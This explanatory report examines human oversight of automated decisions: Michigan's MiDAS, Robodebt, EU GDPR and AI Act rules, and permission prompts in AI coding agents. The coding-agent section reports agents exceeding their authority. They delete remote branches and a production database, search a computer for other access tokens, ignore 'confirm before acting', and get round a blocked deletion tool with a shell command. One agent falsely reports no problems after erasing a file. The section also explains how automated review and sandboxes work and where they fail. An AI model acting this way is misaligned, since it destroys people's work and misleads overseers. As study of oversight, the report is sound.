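| Default on silence | A finding of fraud, which becomes final after 30 days | The averaged income stands, and so does the debt |

The entries for the decision deadline weaken the case for letting either system act when it received no reply. Patriot crews and F-16 pilots couldn't move their deadlines, but Michigan had paid Bauserman his last benefits almost seven months before it sent the questionnaire, and Robodebt pursued payments that were several years old. Delay does cause some problems, because people move or spend the money, and the agency may still be paying someone who isn't eligible. But an agency could stop a suspicious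 current payment quickly and take longer over a past debt.

### The agencies' case for automation

Both agencies had more possible overpayments than their staff could check. Australian officials had investigated roughly 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and Robodebt sent about that many letters a week at its height. Michigan wanted MiDAS to make fraud decisions faster and better. McClallen reports in *Audit* that the state auditor put spending on the system at $60.8 million.

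Some of the overpayments were real. The Michigan agency upheld about 52.5% of the fraud findings covered by its May 2017 progress report. A later audit found that the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including claims in the names of people in prison (Michigan Public, *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023). Without checking its payments, an agency would waste public money and might have less for people entitled to it.

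These losses justify automated searches for suspicious claims, but not treating silence as an admission. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. A criminal conviction requires evidence or a guilty plea, so the agency could evidently pursue fraud without relying on unanswered questionnaires.

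The savings were also smaller than they looked. Much of the work moved from officials to recipients, who had to find old payslips and write appeals. Wrong decisions then created more work for the agencies, and Robodebt cost the government more than it saved.

### Would a longer window have helped?

An invented example shows the benefits and limits of giving people more time to reply. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 700 of whom owe nothing. Half of them see the notice. Of those who see it, 60% reply within ten days and 90% within sixty, and every innocent person who replies clears her name.

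| Window | Share who see the notice | Innocent people found liable through silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% | 490 |
| 60 days | 50% | 385 |
| 10 days | 90% | 322 |
| 60 days | 90% | 133 |

With the original notice, even an unlimited window would leave 350 innocent people with a debt, because they never learn that they need to object. In this example, better notice alone helps more than a longer window alone, though with other numbers the longer window could help more. The two improvements work best together, since extra time helps only people who have seen the notice.

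In the real cases, too, a longer window would have helped some people but not others. Bauserman answered the questionnaire after 53 days, so a 60-day window would have been long enough for him, but only if someone had read his reply. Broe needed about nine months. Extra weeks would have given Robodebt recipients more time to look for payslips, but would not have helped Amato while her letters were going to the wrong address.

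Sending a case to an employee when the person doesn't respond would protect people whom no notice reaches. None of the 490 people in the first row would then automatically owe money. With an error rate of 85%, the cost model for approval and veto favours stopping when no one responds, unless a missed fraud does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a false accusation. European law grants a right to human intervention for some automated decisions, but this right gives less protection if people have to ask for it, because someone who hasn't seen the decision won't ask.

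A new default would take staff time, and the 44% reversal rate in Michigan shows that adding an employee isn't enough. The employee would also need a duty to look for evidence and to drop the case if there was none. In Bauserman's case, that would have meant asking Eaton when it paid the bonus and what the bonus was for.

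## European law on automated decisions and human oversight

Two main European Union laws govern which decisions organisations may automate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives rights to the person a decision affects. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Both laws rely on a human who can correct the system, but neither sets a minimum time for the review.

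### Decisions a machine may not take alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article the same way, so the ban applies even if the person never objects.

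An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The exceptions change what happens if nobody acts. Under the general ban, a program's proposal to refuse a loan has no effect until a human adopts it, which is an approval rule. Under the contract exception, the refusal takes effect at once and stands unless the applicant objects, and Article 22 doesn't suspend it while the objection awaits review. Someone who wants a car loan may lose little if the lender reverses the refusal three weeks later, but someone buying a house may lose it to another buyer before anyone reads her objection.

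### When a credit score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

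In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to set up, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender would be unable to explain it without knowing how it was calculated.

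An allocation record for such a loan might list the lender's employee as choosing and SCHUFA's program as only proposing. After this ruling, that entry is correct only if the employee's choice makes a difference in practice.

The Court gave no threshold for "strongly", and the rate at which employees agree with the score can't be used to set one. If a score is very accurate, a careful loan officer will agree with it nearly every time, as Douer and Meyer's model of responsibility predicts, but so will an officer who never opens a file. A lender could tell the two apart by including test applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many its officers correct.

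### What a credit agency has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's finances too poorly. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer and the agency disagreed about what that phrase meant.

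The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that the agency might meet the standard by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

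Suppose an agency tells an applicant that two unpaid phone bills lowered her score from 640 to 560, and that the lender's limit is 600. She can now check whether the bills were hers, and she knows that correcting them would put her back above the limit. A formula with forty weights would be more complete, but she couldn't use it to decide what to dispute. This is why the Court linked the explanation to the right to contest the decision. Michigan's fraud questionnaires did not state what the claimant had supposedly done wrong, so the right to reply was of little use.

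If an agency objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's.

### What the AI Act requires of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

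- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

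These provisions give overseers several ways to veto an automated decision, but they don't specify whether the system must wait for approval before acting on it. A program that refuses loans immediately and lets an officer reverse the refusals later could comply, and so could one that holds each refusal until an officer approves it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is an approval rule, so the deployer may not act if either person fails to answer.

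The second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%, but if the same blurred image misleads both every time, the figure stays at 30%. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act), the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary delay, and the checkers may include the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Since these authorities are obvious users of the technology, the waiver could remove much of the rule's effect.

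Article 14 covers fewer systems than its general wording suggests. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits, but the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The bank program that blocks suspicious transfers would therefore fall outside Article 14, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply if a block seriously affected the customer. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Michigan's if-then logic trees might have been excluded for that reason, but the GDPR covers all automated processing.

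### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The EU has adopted the part on the AI Act, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postpones Articles 14 and 26 but doesn't change their wording. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

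| Systems | Original date for Articles 14 and 26 | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Older systems intended for private companies have no final deadline for compliance. The high-risk rules apply to a system marketed before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in a recital that this also covers later copies of the same model. A lender could buy a scoring system in 2030 and use it without meeting Article 14 if the first copy was on the market by November 2027 and the design has stayed the same.

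Some product makers may also get lighter duties. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Article 14 and other requirements in those cases. Machinery moves out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028.

The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that people working with AI knew enough about it. They must now support the development of that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

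The changes to the GDPR are not yet final. The Commission proposed to replace the ban in Article 22 with a list of situations in which organisations may automate decisions. It also wanted to let them use the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision. Data protection authorities currently read the word "necessary" in that exception strictly, and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. The Commission's wording would therefore let organisations make more decisions without human approval, leaving the person affected to object.

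Member states resisted this. In March, the digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' draft appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. A revised text restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. By June, when the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) appeared, governments had worked through five compromise texts, and the latest would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR.

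The governments announced their common position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported a day later in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The original Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament adopt an amendment.

### The two laws as allocation records

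| Field | GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Use of a high-risk AI system's output |
| Actor type | A machine may not decide alone, unless an exception applies | A machine may propose or decide; a human oversees it; two humans must confirm a remote biometric match |
| Option set | The person may ask for a human, give her view and contest; no list of remedies | The overseer may disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
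| Veto window | No length specified | No length specified |
| Notice | The person learns that a machine decides, the logic involved and the likely consequences | The overseer learns the system's limits and how to interpret it; the deployer tells people that it is using a listed system to help decide about them |
| Decision deadline | The organisation must respond to a request within one month, or three in complex cases | None specified |
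| Default on silence | Under the ban, no automated decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, the decision stands | None specified, except that an unconfirmed biometric match leads to no action |

The GDPR's one-month limit for responding prevents an organisation from ignoring an objection indefinitely, but it doesn't set a minimum time for considering the objection. An employee could reject the objection in ten seconds and still meet the deadline.

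A single minimum review time would be hard to write into either law, because a doctor may need several minutes to check a scan, while the overseer of a factory robot may have to stop it within a second. Legislators could instead require each organisation to measure how long a competent review takes and to allow at least that much time. The Omnibus creates an opportunity for this by adding Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must publish guidelines.

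### Twenty-five seconds per case

A hypothetical lender illustrates how the missing minimum affects reviewers. Its program proposes 2,000 refusals a day, and two officers, each working seven hours, have to confirm them. They have about 25 seconds per case. If a proper review takes six minutes, the two can complete only 140 a day, and the lender would need 29 officers to review every case.

If a court or regulator accepts those 25 seconds as genuine human involvement, the decisions aren't solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply and gives the applicants no right to ask for a further review. If it considers them a formality, Article 22 applies and the lender needs one of the exceptions. Under the contract exception, the lender has to offer human intervention to anyone who asks.

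The second outcome could be better for applicants. Suppose the lender stops the quick checks and 100 of the 2,000 people ask for a human review. The same two officers would then have more than eight minutes per case. Suppose also that 200 of the refusals are wrong, and that officers catch 5% of errors in 25 seconds and 70% in eight minutes.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals an officer reviews | Wrong refusals corrected |
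|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds for every case | 200 | 10 |
| Eight minutes on request, and 40 of the requests come from people wrongly refused | 40 | 28 |
| Eight minutes on request, and 10 of the requests come from people wrongly refused | 10 | 7 |

Review on request works better here only if the people who were wrongly refused are the ones who ask for it. The explanation that the Court required in the Austrian case should help, because people who can see a mistake in their data have a reason to object. But in every row, most wrong refusals stand. To correct more of them, the lender would have to improve the program, hire more officers, or send its officers the cases the program is most likely to get wrong.

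Under the AI Act, a regulator could argue that an officer with 25 seconds lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, or that nobody can oversee the system effectively in that time. The lender could reply that its officers understand the program and have a working override button. No court has ruled on this question because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Nominal and effective review

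Critics think the lender in this example has a strong reason to keep its quick checks. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the GDPR's protections apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can escape them by adding a person. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without evidence that the human has an effect. They also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies give government agencies a loophole for adopting flawed algorithms and avoiding responsibility for the harm.

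Their evidence that reviewers often fail to help is Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the human, adding the human lowered performance. This undermines the assumption that a reviewer always improves a good system. But an average over many tasks can hide cases in which the human catches rare but serious errors, so the analysis doesn't show that review is useless.

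Under the GDPR, anyone may ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. Wilson and colleagues therefore overstate the legal gap in one respect when they write that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. That limit, which comes from Article 22, applies mainly to the right to an explanation of the logic.

The EU's data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 with a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

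Article 86 of the AI Act reduces the benefit of adding a nominal human. It gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions, even if a human took part. The Omnibus didn't postpone this article, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then.

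These rules do not specify what a reviewer has to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone reliably enough that the human and AI together do better than either could alone.

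By this definition, an officer with an override button provides oversight only if she can recognise an error and has enough control to correct it. Gaube and colleagues count the time available for review among the organisational conditions, and they include it in their worked example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. An organisation that filled in their template would have to record the 25 seconds available for review, and a regulator could find that record.

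The definition is hard to apply because a lender has to estimate what would have happened without its officers to show that they reduce harm, and it rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Test applications with known errors would provide partial evidence. The framework is also a research proposal with no legal force, and it doesn't specify how much harm a reviewer must prevent.

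### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a reviewer who approves everything unread should not count. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A minister may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The EU leaves this test mostly to guidelines and courts, while the UK now has it in statute.

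However, the same Act removed the general ban for most decisions. Organisations in Britain may automate these decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Britain defines human involvement more clearly than the EU does, but the definition matters less because most decisions may be made without such involvement.

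California's privacy regulations are more specific about the reviewer. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, have to comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

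California sets no minimum time either, but a regulator can check whether its second condition is met. An officer with 25 seconds can't analyse a score together with an applicant's bank statements and employment history, so the lender would have to let applicants opt out of the automated decision or, under one of the exceptions, appeal to a human who can overturn it. Either way, the automated decision goes ahead for anyone who doesn't respond.

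## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes, runs and corrects software on the user's computer, with the user's own access to files and servers. Examples include Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Programmers who use coding agents may have to answer a permission prompt every few seconds, often with only a line of text to go on, whereas the lender's officers had about 25 seconds to review each refusal. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working.

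### What a coding agent asks

A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).
2. The harness, the program that runs the model's tools, checks the action against its rules. A rule may allow the action, forbid it or require a question.
3. If a rule requires a question, the agent stops and the screen shows the command.
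4. The programmer answers yes for this once, yes without further questions (for the session or permanently), or no.
5. The harness runs or drops the command and reports back to the model, which proposes the next action.

This is an approval rule. If the programmer doesn't answer, four of the five harnesses that Joshi checked simply wait.

Choosing "Don't ask again" can approve far more than the action on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Codex prompt from a task to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense shell script and offered an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Choosing that option would also approve later commands that begin the same way, whichever file they change.

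Developers of coding agents offer several alternatives to a prompt for each action.

| Arrangement | What the human decides | What happens if she does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Yes or no to one command | The command doesn't run |
| Standing rules | Which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about | Allowed actions run |
| Sandbox | Which folders and network addresses the agent may use | Commands run inside the boundary; the agent has to ask before crossing it |
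| Plan approval | Whether the agent's outline of the task is right | The planned work doesn't start |
| Automated review | Whether to let another model check the actions | Actions that the reviewing model accepts run |

In a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) explains why a sandbox must restrict both files and network access. Without network limits, an agent tricked by an attacker could send out secret files, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, though that figure measures interruptions rather than harm.

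Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking tests and builds. Some harnesses then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers encourage users to switch the sandbox off. Even a working sandbox doesn't stop an agent from deleting the files inside it.

### A routine command with hidden effects

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program written in the language Rust, and the agent asks to run `cargo build`. This is the standard command for compiling a Rust project, and she has probably typed it many times herself. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, this is what her approval sets off:

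1. The build tool runs scripts that belong to outside packages the project uses. These scripts have the same access to her files as she does.
2. One package is malicious. Its script reads her SSH key, a file that lets whoever holds it log in to her servers.
3. The script also changes the settings of her command line.

The prompt was accurate, but reading it more carefully would not have helped, because the command is the same when every package is harmless. She would have had to inspect every package's scripts to tell the difference. If she had chosen "don't ask again", her answer would also have covered packages added later. Approving `python3 setup.py` has the same problem, since it authorises whatever code the file contains.

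An agent's account of what it did may be wrong. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward stated that no problems had occurred.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that asks the user to review a command's effects instead of the command itself. It lets the build run but holds all file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. Because reading a secret can't be undone, it asks before a program opens sensitive files. The programmer would see a request to read her SSH key, which she could refuse without knowing anything about the build.

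In a test of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), and the user had fewer questions to answer. Eleven tasks is a small sample. YoloFS also protects only files, so it could not undo a change that a command had already made on a remote server.

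### The deleted branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes adapted versions of several entries from the company's internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. One entry concerns branches, the separate lines of work in a software project. A branch often exists both on a programmer's computer and on a server that colleagues share.

A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic says that in one of its past incidents, an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction.

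| Field | Deleted branches |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete remote branches that match a pattern; the request set no limit on number or location |
| Actor type | A human set the goal; the machine chose the branches and executed the deletion; the log entry names no approver |
| Option set | One action, drawn up by the machine |
| Veto window | None recorded |
| Notice | None recorded before the deletion |
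| Decision deadline | The moment the server deletes the branches; nothing required haste |
| Default on silence | Not recorded; with a prompt the branches would have stayed, and with automatic approval they would have gone |

Requiring approval makes sense here because a wrong deletion could destroy colleagues' work, while waiting for an answer would only have left some old branches in place for longer. But the user might have made the same mistake if the prompt had shown only the search pattern. A useful prompt would have listed each branch's name and owner, and offered to delete only the local copies.

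The log has other, similar entries. An agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, although it might have been someone else's. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching the computer for other access tokens.

An approval rule has to be part of the harness or the operating system, where the model can't skip it, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

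In the best-known case, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database in July 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to an overly broad sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. On that account, the decision that mattered was where to set the sandbox's limits, and somebody made it before the agent had proposed anything.

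### 290 reports of damage

To find out how such failures arise, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. Somebody had suffered harm in 158 cases, another 49 reports demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to either. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

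| Source of the problem | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Asked to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
| The harness | 218 | A rule blocked the built-in deletion tool, so the agent deleted files with a shell command |
| The user's review | 105 | A user had switched off the prompts, or approved a command without being able to see its effects |

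Many reports involve more than one source. Of the 105 linked to user review, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, so six involved both. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent prompts with little information lead people to approve everything.

The counts can't prove that order of events. They also don't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports. In mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off. The similarity between these figures means little, because the reports cover 13 harnesses and two years in which habits changed.

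### How closely people read

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the loan officers, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is how often users approve commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

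The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. It may also be too high, because real mistakes are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The decline during sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an alternative to manual review.

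Programmers' own accounts are more flattering, but they also admit to lapses. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.
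- 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests.

These habits would not protect anyone from the malicious package, because `cargo build` is an expected request with no mention of deletion. Respondents were also more willing to grant read-only access (98.1%), but reading is enough to expose a secret, and leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

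*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) used a survey from August and September 2026 to compare how 203 developers review an agent's code with how they approve its actions. The survey covered seven kinds of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secrets. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance.

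Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Some developers may come across incidents because they approve actions carelessly, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge causes carelessness.

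Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes to each file, less often approved four of the riskier kinds of action without careful review. A diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, which a command usually doesn't.

### Rules written in advance

People could avoid most prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

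One group approved every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
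| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, people had explicitly approved 133.

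People who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts for it, which explains part of the difference in approval rates. But the rules group also blocked less overall, even counting the actions that its "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment didn't test this. Recruitment was also uneven, because the study added participants to the rules group after random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable.

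Experienced users of coding agents often write rules that approve too much in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run any code, so in practice they allowed almost anything.

### When a model gives the approval

Practice changed quickly in 2026. In April, Wang and colleagues found no system that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions. From 14 August, Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other apps would follow within a week.

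Anthropic describes how the review works:

1. Reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project, need no review.
2. A model checks every other action, first with a quick yes or no that errs towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the model reasons about whether the user authorised it.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way.
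5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns to asking the human.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.

When given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share of blocked commands by only about half a percentage point. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

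Auto mode did somewhat worse on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that even a perfect model can't recover an intention the user never expressed. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

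The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

Automated review can refer a flagged action to a person or send it back to the agent. In the permission-policy experiment, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. In auto mode, a blocked action goes back to the agent. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model missed 17% of dangerous commands and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if an agent proposed 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, the model would miss about two dangerous commands and wrongly flag about 40 harmless ones.

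| Arrangement | Prompts for the human | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Human approves every command and catches 13.6% of dangerous ones | 10,000 | 8.6 |
| Model blocks whatever it flags | 0 | 1.7 |
| Model flags, then a human approves 46% of the dangerous ones | 48 | 5.5 |

The table is only a rough illustration, because its figures come from different studies. A human who reviews only the flagged commands can't catch any that the model wrongly let through. She can only release commands that it would have blocked, so her review is worthwhile if blocking the 40 or so false alarms would be very disruptive. In coding it usually isn't, because the agent can often find another route.

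### Approval gives way to interruption

Experienced users were approving less by hand even before auto mode became the default. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study of Claude Code use in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

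Developers' reasons for intervening suggest that this strategy is sensible. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A wrong direction is easier to recognise after several steps than in any single prompt. Approving each step also takes a long time. Anthropic found in about 400,000 sessions that one instruction sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. At ten seconds each, a hundred approvals would take about 17 minutes.

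However, interrupting an agent works as a veto only if the programmer has time to do it. If the agent spends twenty minutes restructuring a program in the wrong way, a programmer who notices after five can stop it and prevent most of the wasted work. If it deletes the branches on a server, the command may finish before she has read it. Under automatic approval, she can therefore veto the course of a task but not a quick command.

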